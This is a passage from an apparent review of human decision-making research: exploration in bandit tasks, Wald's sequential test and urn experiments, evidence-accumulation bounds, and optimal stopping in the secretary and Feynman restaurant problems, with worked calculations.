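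Win-stay lose-shift needs almost no memory, and its win-stay rule matches the optimal policy, which never leaves an option that has just succeeded. But because it switches after every failure, it never settles on the better option. If two options give a reward 80% and 40% of the time, a person who follows the strategy strictly leaves the better one after 20% of choices and the worse one after 60%, and so chooses the better option 75% of the time in a long game. They get a reward 70% of the time, halfway between choosing at random (60%) and always choosing the better option (80%). If the options give a reward 30% and 10% of the time, they choose the better one only 56% of the time and get a reward 21% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice.

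The finding that half the players used win-stay lose-shift depends heavily on which other strategies were considered. Steyvers and colleagues tested their method on simulated players and identified nearly all of them correctly, but every simulated player used one of the four strategies, and real players may have used another. Hudja and Woods fitted a longer list of existing strategies to their own participants, and a looser version of win-stay lose-shift again best described about half of them (109 of 215). They then added three new strategies, two of which combine the whole record of rewards with a preference for the option chosen last. With these included, win-stay lose-shift best described five people.

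### Exploring too often, and the wrong option

Hudja and Woods's experiment gives the clearest comparison with Bayesian-optimal choice, because participants knew exactly how the computer had set the reward rates. Each person played 30 games with two or three boxes of tickets, and the games ended either after 25 draws or at random. The researchers counted a choice as non-myopic if the person chose a box with a lower expected reward rate than another box.

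| Design | Non-myopic choices: people (ideal agent) | Switches between boxes | Truly best box chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes, random end | 18% (3%) | 12% (11%) | 73% (82%) |
| Two boxes, 25 draws | 19% (3%) | 15% (13%) | 70% (80%) |
| Three boxes, random end | 25% (6%) | 17% (13%) | 63% (72%) |
| Three boxes, 25 draws | 30% (6%) | 20% (14%) | 59% (69%) |

People made non-myopic choices about five times as often as the ideal agent, so they seem to have explored far too much. But when two boxes had the same expected rate, they explored too little. The ideal agent breaks such ties in favour of the less-known box, except on the last draw. In the two-box games, people chose the less-known box less than 20% of the time if they had not drawn from it on the previous turn.

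These results are compatible because a non-myopic choice need not be an attempt to learn. For example, someone may have drawn four wins and six losses from the left box, for an expected rate of 0.42, and one win and one loss from the right box, for 0.50. Drawing from the left box again counts as non-myopic, but it offers less expected reward and less information than drawing from the right box, so the ideal agent would never do it. Someone who stays too long with a familiar box, or picks a worse one by accident, can therefore have a high exploration score while learning very little.

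In the two-box games with a random end, people switched boxes about as often as the ideal agent overall, but too little early on and too much later. From the second to the tenth draw, they switched 20% of the time and the ideal agent 25%. After the 25th draw, they switched 6% of the time and the ideal agent 3%. The ideal agent switches only after failures, and it fails on fewer than half of its draws, so it must switch after more than half of its early failures. People switched after a third of theirs. They also switched after 6% of successes.

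Hudja and Woods calculated that an otherwise ideal player would have to choose at random on 33% to 42% of draws to match people's non-myopic choices. Their better-fitting strategies spread the mistakes less evenly. In the simplest form, with two boxes, the chance of drawing from the same box again is

1 / (1 + exp[−*λ* × (value of this box − value of the other + premium)])

The values come either from expected reward rates or from a running score that rises after wins and falls after losses. A low *λ* makes choices more random, especially when the boxes look similar. The premium is an advantage given to the current box. With a premium of 0.05, the current box still has an even chance of being chosen again when it looks five percentage points worse than the other. Strategies with a premium best described more than three quarters of the participants, and they did almost as well with 59 new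 people who played shorter games.

### Acting as if the options change

A person might also return to a poor option because they suspect it has improved. In *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, Zhang and Yu looked for this in the games of the same 451 volunteers. They predicted each choice by pairing a learning rule with a policy. One learning rule assumed that reward rates are fixed, and the other, the dynamic belief model, assumed that they change from time to time. The policies included the optimal one, win-stay lose-shift, the knowledge gradient, and a rule that chooses at random a fixed share of the time and otherwise takes the option that looks best.

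A model combining forgetful learning with the knowledge gradient best predicted choices in held-out games. Players behaved as if each reward rate had a 19% chance of being replaced before every choice, although the experimenters had told them the rates were fixed. Their policy was partly myopic, since the knowledge gradient is calculated only one observation ahead.

With a 19% chance of change, a player's estimate for an unused option drifts quickly towards 0.38, the mean of Zhang and Yu's fitted prior. After five choices elsewhere, an option that looked 75% likely to pay looks only 51% likely, while one that looked 20% likely looks 32% likely. Because the estimates are now closer, it makes sense to check options that the ideal agent would have discarded for good. Some of the excess exploration may therefore come from a reasonable policy applied to a mistaken belief.

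The evidence for this combination is modest. The version of the knowledge gradient with forgetting beat the version with fixed rates by a barely statistically significant margin. When Zhang and Yu fitted each player separately, the rule with a fixed share of random choices did nearly as well, and it described early choices better. None of the models fully reproduced how often players left an option that had just rewarded them.

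### Pessimism about untried options

The fitted prior mean of 0.38 is too low, because the games' reward rates averaged 0.50. In *Why so gloomy?*, Guo and Yu investigated whether people really expect such low reward rates. They presented the bandit task as ice fishing, with four holes and fifteen attempts per game. Each of 107 students played 50 games on each of four lakes. Attempts succeeded 67% of the time on average on two lakes and 33% on the other two. Before starting on a lake, the students learned whether fish were abundant there and saw a report of catches at 20 spots.

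After each game, 32 of the students estimated the success rate of the holes they had never tried. Results from other holes gave no information about these, so the best estimate was the lake's average. The students' estimates were significantly below that average on three of the four lakes, all except the poor lake where the holes differed little. Estimates hardly varied from lake to lake, so the students seem to have expected no more from an untried hole on a rich lake than on a poor one.

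The students still earned only slightly less than the ideal agent. Guo and Yu's simulations suggest that pessimism helps people who choose probabilistically. In their model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its estimated rate raised to a power. Suppose the power is 6, one hole has an estimated rate of 0.75 and the other three are untried. A student who correctly expects 0.67 from untried holes on a rich lake would choose the good hole only 40% of the time, because the other three seem almost as attractive. A student who expects 0.35 would choose it 97% of the time. An ideal agent doesn't need this pessimism, because it can hold the correct belief and still choose the best option every time.

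The students' reports are not conclusive alone. People may understate the value of options they rejected, and students asked for a number 200 times may have stopped thinking about their answers. Guo and Yu reply that a dislike of rejected options would not explain why estimates fell further short on the rich lakes, but a student who always gave the same low figure would produce that pattern. The students' choices are better evidence. When Guo and Yu fitted the forgetful model to them, the best-fitting prior means were also low and similar across lakes.

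This experiment weakens the case for the knowledge gradient. Zhang and Yu had not compared it with the probabilistic rule that Guo and Yu used. Adding a knowledge-gradient term to that rule raised the average probability it gave to the students' actual choices only from 0.4248 to 0.4250. The term improved predictions for 44 students, worsened them for 44 and left 19 unchanged. Forgetful learning again predicted choices better than learning with fixed rates.

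### Directed and random exploration

Ordinary bandit games are poorly suited to testing whether people value information. Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, explain that people choose good options more often and so learn more about them. The options they know least are usually the ones that looked worst, so researchers can't tell whether people avoid those options because they seem bad or because they are unfamiliar.

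Robert Wilson and colleagues designed the Horizon Task in 2014 to get around this. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes the task as a choice between two options, each paying points that vary around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, so the player sees either two results from each option or three from one and one from the other. The player then makes either one free choice or six.

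With one choice left, information is worthless. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that behaviour in these games therefore gives a baseline for how much a person likes or dislikes unfamiliar options and how erratically they choose. An increase above that baseline when six choices remain is exploration. It can take two forms:

- **Directed exploration** is a greater tendency to choose the option with only one result.
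- **Random exploration** is a greater tendency to choose the option with the lower average when both have two results.

Wilson and colleagues found that people sought more information and chose more randomly when they had six choices left than when they had one. The increase in randomness is the more surprising result. Carelessness alone would produce the same number of errors in both cases, but people became less consistent when a stray choice might teach them something. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* describes this as adding noise to the values of the options, and notes that the right amount of noise can bring performance close to optimal.

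In 2018 Samuel Gershman connected the two forms with two of the shortcuts for bandit problems. The upper-confidence-bound rule is directed, because of its bonus for uncertainty, and Thompson sampling is random. With two options and bell-shaped beliefs, *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* gives its chance of choosing A as

Φ[(mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²)]

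where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and, in this simple version, the uncertainties have their full weight. Suppose A has an estimated mean of 55 points with an uncertainty of 5, and B a mean of 50 with an uncertainty of 12. If the bonus equals the uncertainty, the directed rule scores A at 60 and B at 62, and chooses B. Thompson sampling chooses A with probability Φ(5/13), or 65%. If the two uncertainties change places, the directed rule switches to A, by 67 to 55, but Thompson sampling still chooses A 65% of the time. Directed exploration therefore depends on which option is more uncertain, and random exploration on how much uncertainty there is in total. Gershman found that people's choices responded to both. The neat separation holds only for two options.

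How much exploration counts as directed depends on the researcher's assumptions about how people learn. Guo and Yu reanalysed data from 21 people who each played 128 games with three options. In each game, people were told which option to pick for the first six choices. In half of the games, these choices gave four results from one option, two from another and none from the third. Assuming that people believed the options could change improved the predictions for all but one person. Under this assumption, uncertainty accounted for more than half of the first free choices, considerably more than under a standard learning model.

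One reason is that the forgetful model gave untried options a very low estimated reward. Suppose the options already tried have averaged 35 points. If a model's estimate for an untried option starts at 40, choosing that option looks like seeking reward. If the estimate has fallen to 25, the same choice can only be information seeking or randomness. The larger uncertainty bonus therefore partly compensates for the low estimate of untried options.

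These results seem to conflict with those of Hudja and Woods, whose participants often passed over the less-known box. A tendency to repeat the last choice may explain the difference. In the Horizon Task, the dictated choices come before the player has chosen anything, while Hudja and Woods's figure covers cases in which the person had just drawn from the better-known box. People may value information, but not enough to overcome their reluctance to switch.

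### Exploring without any reward

If reward makes people stay with familiar options, they should stop doing so when there is no reward to collect. In *Human Exploration Strategically Balances Approaching and Avoiding Uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy tested 194 people who earned nothing while they explored. Each round had four tables, each with two decks of cards, and every card was one of two colours. On each trial, participants chose between two of the tables and turned over a card at the one they chose. After an unpredictable number of trials, always at least ten, they had to say which deck on each table contained more of a particular colour, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

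The researchers compared people's choices with three strategies for gathering information. The most demanding is to calculate how much the next card is likely to reduce uncertainty about each table. A simpler one is to choose the table the person is less certain about, and the simplest is to choose the table with the fewest cards seen. Even the most demanding strategy involves planning only one card ahead, because the fully optimal plan is too hard to compute. The strategy based on current uncertainty predicted people's choices best. On most trials they chose the table they were less certain about, and those who did so more consistently scored better on the test.

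When they knew very little about either table, however, they preferred the one they knew more about. Abir and colleagues estimated that the preference reversed at a combined uncertainty of 1.28 nats, a unit of information, where total ignorance about both tables would be 1.39. If the uncertainty is equal for both tables, 1.28 nats corresponds to being about 66% sure which deck has more of a colour, so the reversal affects only the most uncertain choices, such as those near the start of a round. People who avoided uncertainty more strongly at that stage did no worse on the test.

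People also tended to return to the table they had chosen last, and they were faster to return than to switch. There was no reward to cause this, so the tendency to repeat choices that Hudja and Woods observed is probably not just a response to winning. The habit did no obvious harm in this task, and people who repeated their choices more did slightly better on the test. Abir and colleagues suggest that concentrating on one table makes its cards easier to remember. Hudja and Woods displayed the full counts, so their participants needed this help less, but they may already have had the habit.

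### Experiments that found too little exploration

Some economic experiments reached the opposite conclusion from Hudja and Woods. In 1995 Robert Meyer and Yong Shi asked people to choose repeatedly between airlines, and found that they experimented too little with promising options and too much with unpromising ones. In 2012 Christopher Anderson asked people what certain payment they would value as much as an uncertain option they could try repeatedly, which is in effect their own Gittins index. Their answers were below the optimum, so they undervalued the chance to experiment, but they offered too much to be told the option's true average.

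Anderson explained both results by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds. An ambiguity-averse person avoids trying an unknown option but will pay to learn its odds. This aversion can affect choices more when an option with known odds is also available. Hudja and Woods classify both experiments as problems with only one unknown option, so participants could always choose one whose odds they knew. In Hudja and Woods's own games, all the boxes were equally unknown at the start, so participants had no such alternative.

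The number of unknown options also affects whether random mistakes look like too much exploration or too little. In Hudja and Woods's two-box games, the ideal agent makes non-myopic choices 3% of the time. A player who follows the optimal policy but chooses at random a fifth of the time would make them about 12% of the time and seem to explore too much. In the earlier example with one known option, one unknown option and three choices left, the ideal agent always tries the unknown option first. The same player would do so only 90% of the time and seem to explore too little. When the optimal rate is close to 0% or 100%, random errors can move people away from it in only one direction.

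The experiments also measure different things. Anderson asked participants directly what an uncertain option was worth, while Hudja and Woods counted choices of an option with a lower expected rate, whatever the reason. The closest measure to Anderson's in their data is the choice between equally good boxes, where people also undervalued information. Meyer and Shi's result is less of an exception than it appears, because people who stay too long with a poor box are experimenting too much with an unpromising option. On this reading, people generally seek too little information, and their excess exploration is largely made up of choices that are poor ways to get it.

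### When experience carries over

In all these experiments the researchers treated each game as a new problem, but outside the laboratory people often meet the same options in a new setting. Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice*, extended Meyer and Shi's airline task to study this. Their 305 participants chose among the same three fictitious airlines for ten flights on each of ten routes. Each airline's chance of being on time varied from route to route around its own average. In the easiest of four versions, those averages were 20%, 50% and 80%, and the chances varied relatively little between routes.

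Participants improved within each route and from one route to the next. In the easiest version, they chose the route's best airline about 0.29 more times on each successive route, so by the last route they chose it on about 2.6 more of the ten flights than on the first. This improvement from route to route was less than half as large in the two versions whose airlines had more similar averages.

Carrying over experience changes which choices count as good exploration. A traveller who starts afresh expects 50% from every airline, and after one delay expects 33% from that one, so it makes sense to try another. For a traveller who has learned the airlines' general standards in the easiest version, one delay lowers the estimate for the best airline only from 80% to 70%. It would take five delays in a row to bring it below the 50% expected of the middle airline. An experimenter who looked only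 at this route might mistake the traveller's correct use of earlier evidence for habit or too little exploration.

Khosravi and colleagues compared people's choices with policies that carry over nothing, everything or an approximation of what was learned on earlier routes. An ideal agent that carries over everything considers every plausible standard for each airline, weighted by the evidence from those routes. The policy that fitted people best draws one plausible set of standards and plans the route as if it were correct. It also did better than simpler rules that carry over airlines' past results without learning their general standards.

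These travellers used what they had learned elsewhere, whereas Guo and Yu's students seemed to ignore what they knew about each lake. The tasks differed in what people could carry over. An airline kept its name on every route, so people could remember that it was usually late. The fishing holes were new in every game, and only the lake's average stayed the same.

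## Deciding when to stop gathering evidence

An air traveller can learn about an airline only by flying with it, but in many other decisions people can gather evidence before committing. A doctor can order another test before choosing a treatment, and a shopper can read another review before buying. More evidence makes a mistake less likely but takes time or money, so at some point it is better to stop and decide.

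### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in 1945 for a choice between two hypotheses. After each signal, the ideal agent updates its log odds, as in the chip task. It gathers another signal while the log odds lie between two bounds, then chooses once they reach either one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer signals on average.

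The bounds depend on the cost of a signal and the cost of an error. Suppose a correct choice wins a prize of 1 and a wrong one wins nothing, so an error costs 1. If π is the probability of one of the hypotheses and *c* is the price of a signal, the Bellman equation becomes

V(π) = max[ max(π, 1 − π), E V(π′) − *c* ]

where π′ is the belief after the next signal. The first term is the value of choosing the likelier hypothesis now, and the second is the value of buying another signal. The number of signals already bought does not appear in the equation, because that money is gone whatever the agent does next. The bounds therefore stay the same throughout.

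For example, let each signal point to the true hypothesis 70% of the time and cost 0.04, with both hypotheses equally likely at the start. Each signal is then as informative as a chip from Edwards's bags, so again only the lead matters, the number of signals for one hypothesis minus the number for the other. If the agent stops at a lead of *k*, it is right with probability

1 / [1 + (3/7)ᵏ]

Wald's identity, as stated in *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026), is that the expected evidence at stopping equals the expected evidence per observation times the expected number of observations. Here each signal moves the lead towards the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. An agent that stops at a lead of two finishes two ahead for the true hypothesis 84.5% of the time and two behind 15.5% of the time, so its average final lead for the truth is 1.38. It therefore buys 1.38 / 0.4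 = 3.4 signals on average.

| Stop at | Accuracy | Average number of signals | Prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| A lead of one | 70% | 1 | 0.66 |
| A lead of two | 84.5% | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| A lead of three | 92.7% | 6.4 | 0.67 |

Stopping at a lead of two is best at any price per signal between about 0.028 and 0.059. Only the ratio of the price to the prize matters, so the same rule is optimal when a signal costs $4 and the prize is $100.

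An agent that looked only one signal ahead would stop too soon. At a lead of one, the next signal either raises the lead to two or brings it back to zero. Neither outcome gives the agent a reason to choose the other hypothesis, so one more signal is worth nothing on its own. It is worth buying only because the agent can buy more if the lead falls back to zero. With that option, continuing at a lead of one is worth 0.75, compared with 0.70 for stopping.

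Stopping at a lead also takes fewer signals on average than collecting a fixed number. The majority of five signals is correct 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than the sequential rule, which uses 3.4 signals on average. The sequential rule stops sooner when the early signals agree and uses more when they conflict. Being free to stop at a lead can also change which source of evidence is better. In an example from *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling*, a decision maker can get reports about an unknown state from a crowd or from experts. With exactly twenty reports, the crowd produces fewer errors. If the decision maker can stop at a chosen lead and uses twenty reports on average, the experts produce fewer errors, with an error rate of 0.0005% compared with 0.0017% for the crowd.

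Simpler rules can come close to the optimum. In the worked example, someone who stops after two identical signals in a row is right 81% of the time, buys 2.8 signals on average and nets 0.69. This makes it hard to identify people's rules from their earnings. In *Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making*, Busemeyer and Rapoport developed a way to distinguish such rules by the patterns of signals at which people stop. They compared the optimal rule with six others, including stopping after a run of identical signals and stopping after a fixed number of signals.

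### Too few signals when cheap, too many when costly

In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) tested how close people come to Wald's rule. The computer picked one of two urns, which held black and white balls in proportions of 60:40 and 40:60. It then drew a ball from that urn every two seconds, with replacement, until the participant stopped it and guessed the urn. A correct guess paid 20 Australian dollars. Each of the 162 students played 80 rounds at a single price per ball, with $10 to spend on balls in each round.

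| Price per ball | Best lead (average balls) | Students' average lead (average balls) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5 (19.1) | 2.9 (9.4) |
| $0.50 | 2 (3.8) | 2.3 (6.6) |
| $1.00 | 1 (1) | 1.7 (4.2) |

The students bought fewer balls when balls cost more, but they adjusted too little, stopping too early when balls were cheap and too late when they were expensive. They earned 10% to 25% less than they could have, not counting the $10. The shortfall at the lowest price was probably slightly larger than the paper reports. By the formulas in the worked example, stopping at a lead of six would earn $15.87 per round at that price, compared with $15.75 for a lead of five.

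Descamps and colleagues found that only 6.8% of decisions came at exactly the optimal moment, and only 23.5% came within one ball of it.

Several obvious explanations fail because they account for only half of the pattern. Moderate risk aversion could explain stopping early when balls are cheap but not stopping late when they are expensive, and measured attitudes to risk did not differ between the three groups. Regret at having passed up a good moment to stop could explain waiting too long, but the estimated strength of that regret had to change with the price to fit the choices. Students who looked only one ball ahead would have bought a single ball at every price. Describing the prize as a possible loss instead of a possible gain made no clear difference.

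In the 2019 version of the paper, Descamps and colleagues favoured confirmation bias as the explanation. They supposed that once a student leaned towards one urn, the student counted every ball that agreed as more than one ball, with fitted averages from 1.7 to 1.9. Such a student overestimates what the next ball will add when the lead is small, and so buys too many expensive balls. With cheap balls, the student soon feels nearly certain and stops too early. This account put about three quarters of decisions within one ball of the best choice given the biased beliefs, but fitting a separate bias to each student helped it do so. It is also hard to reconcile with the conservatism that people usually show in tasks with balls and urns.

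### How errors alone could produce the pattern

In the published version, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2021) instead attribute the pattern to Fechner errors, which are random mistakes in comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing. These mistakes can have lopsided effects even if they favour neither action, because a person who continues by mistake can still stop after the next ball but can't resume after stopping by mistake.

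When balls are cheap, the best policy requires buying many of them, which gives students many chances to stop too early by mistake. If a student aims for a lead of five but does the opposite of what the rule requires after 10% of balls, the average number bought falls from 19 to about 8, close to the 9.4 that students actually bought. When balls cost $1, the student should stop after the first one, so almost any mistake means buying too many. The same error rate raises the average from 1 to about 1.2.

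The direction is right in both cases, but 1.2 balls is far below the 4.2 that students bought. Larger errors of this kind would not explain the difference. If mistakes are independent from ball to ball and favour neither action, a student continues less than half the time when stopping is better, which limits the average to about 2.3 balls at $1.

Errors that last for a whole round can have a larger effect. A student who should stop at a lead of one, but in each round waits for a lead of one, two or three with equal probability, buys 4.3 balls on average. The student can err in the other direction only by guessing without any evidence. Slow reactions may also have contributed, since a student who hesitated for two seconds automatically paid for another ball. Random errors can therefore explain much of the pattern without any bias towards buying too many or too few balls, but probably not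 if a new error occurs at every ball.

Practice helped only when evidence was expensive. When a ball cost $0.50 or $1, the students bought fewer unnecessary balls as the 80 rounds went on, and by the end of the $1 condition they were buying about one too many. When a ball cost $0.10, they did not improve. The feedback may explain the difference, because an unnecessary $1 ball visibly lowers the payoff in every round, whereas at $0.10, waiting for a lead of five instead of three corrects only about one wrong guess every nine rounds.

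### Choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it

The urn experiment had only one source of evidence, and students could lose money by buying the wrong amount or by misjudging what they had seen. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) fixed the amount of evidence and separated how people choose it from how they interpret it. Each game had four buttons. One showed red 90% of the time and green 10%, while the other three showed each colour half the time. Players pressed one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, then said which button they thought was biased. Some buttons were unavailable in some rounds. The presses themselves earned nothing, so players' only reason to choose a button was to learn.

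The best policy is to always press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one, and to name the most likely button at the end. An ideal agent that follows this policy is right in 67.8% of games. The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right in about 61%.

To divide up the gap, Guiomar and colleagues kept each person's presses and their results but replaced the final answer with the one Bayes' rule favours. This measures two losses:

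- **Sampling loss** is the shortfall that remains after this replacement. It was 1.5 percentage points.
- **Inference loss** is the difference between the Bayesian answers and the person's own. It was 5.8 points.

People therefore gathered nearly the right evidence but often drew the wrong conclusion from it. Drawing the right conclusion is harder than it looks in this game because a green is stronger evidence against a button than a red is for it. A red makes a button 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one, relative to the others, while a green makes it only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely. After two reds and one green, a button has an 18% chance of being the biased one, compared with 27% for each button the player has never pressed, but someone who only counted colours would still choose it. People might also forget earlier results or fail to name the button they consider most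 likely, and the inference loss includes all of these errors.

The small sampling loss may partly reflect the rules of the game. The ideal agent usually presses the same button again after a red, which people tend to do anyway. GPT-5 without extended reasoning pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, yet its sampling loss was only 7.3 points. With extended reasoning, the language models tested, all from 2025, lost more on average through sampling than through inference, whereas people lost more through inference. Guiomar and colleagues used only one set of probabilities, and the best button to press might be less obvious with others.

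### When the bound should fall

A constant bound is optimal when the agent knows how reliable the signals are, every signal costs the same and there is no deadline. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may need to accept less certainty as time passes.

A deadline has the simplest effect, which is to make waiting worth less near the end, when the agent has too few signals left to recover from a setback. In the urn experiment, students could buy at most 100, 20 or 10 balls, depending on the price, and the lead at which it was best to stop fell as they approached that limit. But no more than about 1% of stops in any condition came late enough for the limit to matter.

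A subtler reason is uncertainty about the quality of the evidence. The value of waiting depends on how informative the signals are. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024) shows that optimal decisions in Wald's model can be fast both when problems are very easy and when they are very hard. At a price of 0.04 per signal, the ideal agent in the worked example buys 3.4 signals on average if they are 70% reliable. It buys one if they are 95% reliable, because one is nearly conclusive, and none if they are 51% reliable, because they are not worth the price.

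Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the signals are right 90% of the time or only 50%, and the two are equally likely. A long wait without a clear lead is evidence that the signals are poor. If the first six split three and three, the chance that they are 90% reliable falls from 50% to about 4%. Even if the agent could learn the truth for certain whenever the signals are 90% reliable, its expected prize would rise by only 0.02, less than the cost of one more signal. It should therefore stop and guess, even though the first signal was well worth buying at the start, when its lead was also zero.

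### What bounds people use

Researchers usually have to infer a person's bound from many decisions because they can't see the evidence accumulating. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues avoided this in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules* (2026) by displaying the evidence as the position of a pigeon on a screen. The pigeon wandered at random but drifted towards one of two piles of seeds, and participants pressed a key when they were ready to say which pile it would reach. The pigeon's distance from the centre when they decided, after allowing for reaction time, was their bound. Each block lasted 600 steps, so waiting longer on one decision left fewer steps for the others.

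Three groups of 60 people took part. When the quality of the evidence was fixed and errors were costly, people's bounds declined only slightly over time. People also changed their bounds sensibly between blocks. When the penalty for an error rose from nothing to four coins, they waited for the pigeon to move further from the centre. When the penalty changed to 30 steps, they did not change their bounds systematically, and almost any bound then earned about the same.

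People also waited for a greater distance in blocks where the drift was weaker. This is correct, because a given distance is weaker evidence when the pigeon's path is more erratic. But when trials with strong and weak evidence were mixed unpredictably within a block, they used much the same bound for both and hardly lowered it over time. Someone who could immediately tell the two kinds of trial apart would do better to use a higher bound on the strong ones, where each extra step adds more accuracy.

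In the third group, the quality of the evidence changed partway through each decision, at a time the participants knew in advance. They tended to move their bounds in the direction that would earn more, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between how much a person could gain by raising or lowering the bound and how much they changed it was 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it worsened.

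Other work has found bounds that fall over time. Rosenbaum and colleagues (2022) asked people to report both a choice and their confidence in it. Those who could decide when to answer seemed to require less evidence as time went on, which the researchers describe as an efficient compromise between choosing well and judging one's own accuracy well. Seeing the pigeon may also make a constant bound easier to follow, since people can wait until it reaches a certain point on the screen.

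Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people settle for bounds that are good enough. That fits the worked example, where stopping at a lead of one or three instead of two loses only 5% to 7% of the net reward. The incentives may also have encouraged this. According to the paper's methods section, participants earned a $1 bonus for each block in which they collected at least 80% of the coins an ideal observer would. That rule would give them no financial reason to aim higher, but elsewhere the paper describes the bonus as proportional to the coins earned. The researchers compared people with the best constant bounds, or with bounds that changed once, so their results do not show how much people lost by not lowering their bounds gradually when the quality of the evidence was unpredictable.

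## Deciding when to accept an option

Someone looking for a flat, a job or a cheap flight usually sees the options one at a time and has to decide on each before seeing the rest. The ideal agent accepts an option if it is worth at least as much as the expected value of searching further. This threshold depends on what the searcher knows about future options, whether rejected ones stay available and what counts as success.

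Most experiments use a version of one of three tasks. In the classic secretary problem, an employer learns only how each candidate ranks among those seen so far, can't call back a rejected candidate, and succeeds only by hiring the best one. In a second task, a shopper sees actual prices from a known distribution but can't return to a refused offer. In physicist Richard Feynman's restaurant problem, a diner knows the distribution of restaurant quality, can return to any restaurant already tried, and wants the highest total quality across all the meals of a stay.

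### The secretary problem

The employer's best policy is to let a certain number of candidates go by, then hire the next one who is better than all of them. With three candidates, the employer should let one go by. This policy finds the best candidate in three of the six possible orders, while hiring the first candidate does so in only two.

With many candidates, let *x* be the share that the employer lets go by. Suppose the best candidate arrives after a share *t* of the sequence, with *t* greater than *x*. The employer gets as far as this candidate only if the best of the earlier ones was among those let go, which has probability *x*/*t*. Averaging over the positions the best candidate might have gives

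chance of success = ∫ₓ¹ (*x*/*t*) d*t* = −*x* ln *x*

This is highest when *x* is 1/e, or about 37%, and the chance of success is then also 1/e.

Short sequences are slightly easier. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ideal employer succeeds 41% of the time with seven candidates and 39% with fifteen. If the employer sees actual values and knows their distribution, the success rates rise to 62% and 60%, because the employer doesn't have to pass over early candidates to learn what a good one looks like.

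Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior* that people usually become willing to accept a candidate before they have rejected the first 37%. This is a mistake in laboratory tasks that reward only the best candidate, but it could be a good habit where other candidates have value too. Suppose there are 20 candidates whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The optimal rule for finding the best one rejects the first seven, which succeeds 38% of the time and yields an average quality of 0.76. Rejecting only the first four succeeds 34% of the time but raises the average quality to 0.80.

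### Feynman's solution

In the late 1970s, Feynman had lunch at a Thai restaurant in California with a friend, Ralph Leighton, who couldn't decide between his favourite ginger chicken and something new that might be better. Feynman turned the choice into a mathematical problem and solved it, but never published his solution. In *Feynman's restaurant problem* (2004), Michael Gottlieb used Leighton's story to devise a version that ranks the dishes from 1 to N. In *Resolving Feynman’s restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*, Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered Feynman's notes and proved that his solution is optimal.

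They describe it with restaurants instead of dishes. Each restaurant has a fixed value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one visit reveals it exactly. This is the main difference from a bandit task, where a single good meal might be luck. Suppose *n* nights remain, including tonight, and the best restaurant so far has value *x*. Going back there every night gives a total value of *nx*.

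The alternative is to try one new place tonight, for an expected 1/2, and spend the other *n* − 1 nights at the better of the two. The new place is worse with probability *x*, in which case the diner still has *x*. Otherwise it is better, and its average value is (1 + *x*)/2. The better of the two is therefore worth *x*² + (1 − *x*)(1 + *x*)/2 = (1 + *x*²)/2 per night. The two plans are equally good when

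*nx* = 1/2 + (*n* − 1)(1 + *x*²)/2

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives (*n* − 1)*x*² − 2*nx* + *n* = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

threshold = √*n* / (√*n* + 1)

For example, a diner with six nights left has found a restaurant worth 0.70. Trying a new one lowers tonight's expected value by 0.20 but raises that of each of the other five nights by 0.045, or 0.225 in total, so it is just worth trying. The threshold with six nights left is 0.71.

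This calculation includes only the next new restaurant. That is enough here because the diner's best restaurant so far can never get worse, while the threshold falls every night. If trying a new restaurant isn't worth it tonight, it won't be worth it tomorrow either, so the chance to explore again later gives the diner no reason to explore tonight. Looking only one step ahead was a mistake for someone buying signals because their lead can fall back to zero.

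The thresholds for the other tasks follow from backward induction. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, they are:

| Nights or offers left, including the current one | Restaurants: total counts, return allowed | Offers: accepted value counts, no return | Offers: only the best wins, no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | accept anything | accept anything |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
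| 28 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The diner settles for less because every disappointing meal counts towards the total, whereas a shopper loses nothing by looking at a bad offer. In all three tasks the threshold falls because time is running out. Christian and colleagues describe two related experiments in which the ideal threshold stays constant. Bhatia and colleagues (2021) let people search for as long as they liked but charged a fixed price for each new option. Robert Wilson and colleagues (2020) used a game that had the same chance of ending after every choice.

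### One stay in an unfamiliar city

Christian and colleagues gave the restaurant problem to 2,520 people in the United States. Each person made a single sequence of choices over 7, 14 or 28 nights and earned a bonus in proportion to their total score. Restaurant scores came from one of four distributions, all with a mean of 50. In the uniform distribution, every score from 0 to 100 was equally likely. In the triangular one, most restaurants were fairly good and the maximum score was 75. In the exponential and power-law ones, most restaurants were poor and a few were superb. Participants saw 84 sample scores before they started.

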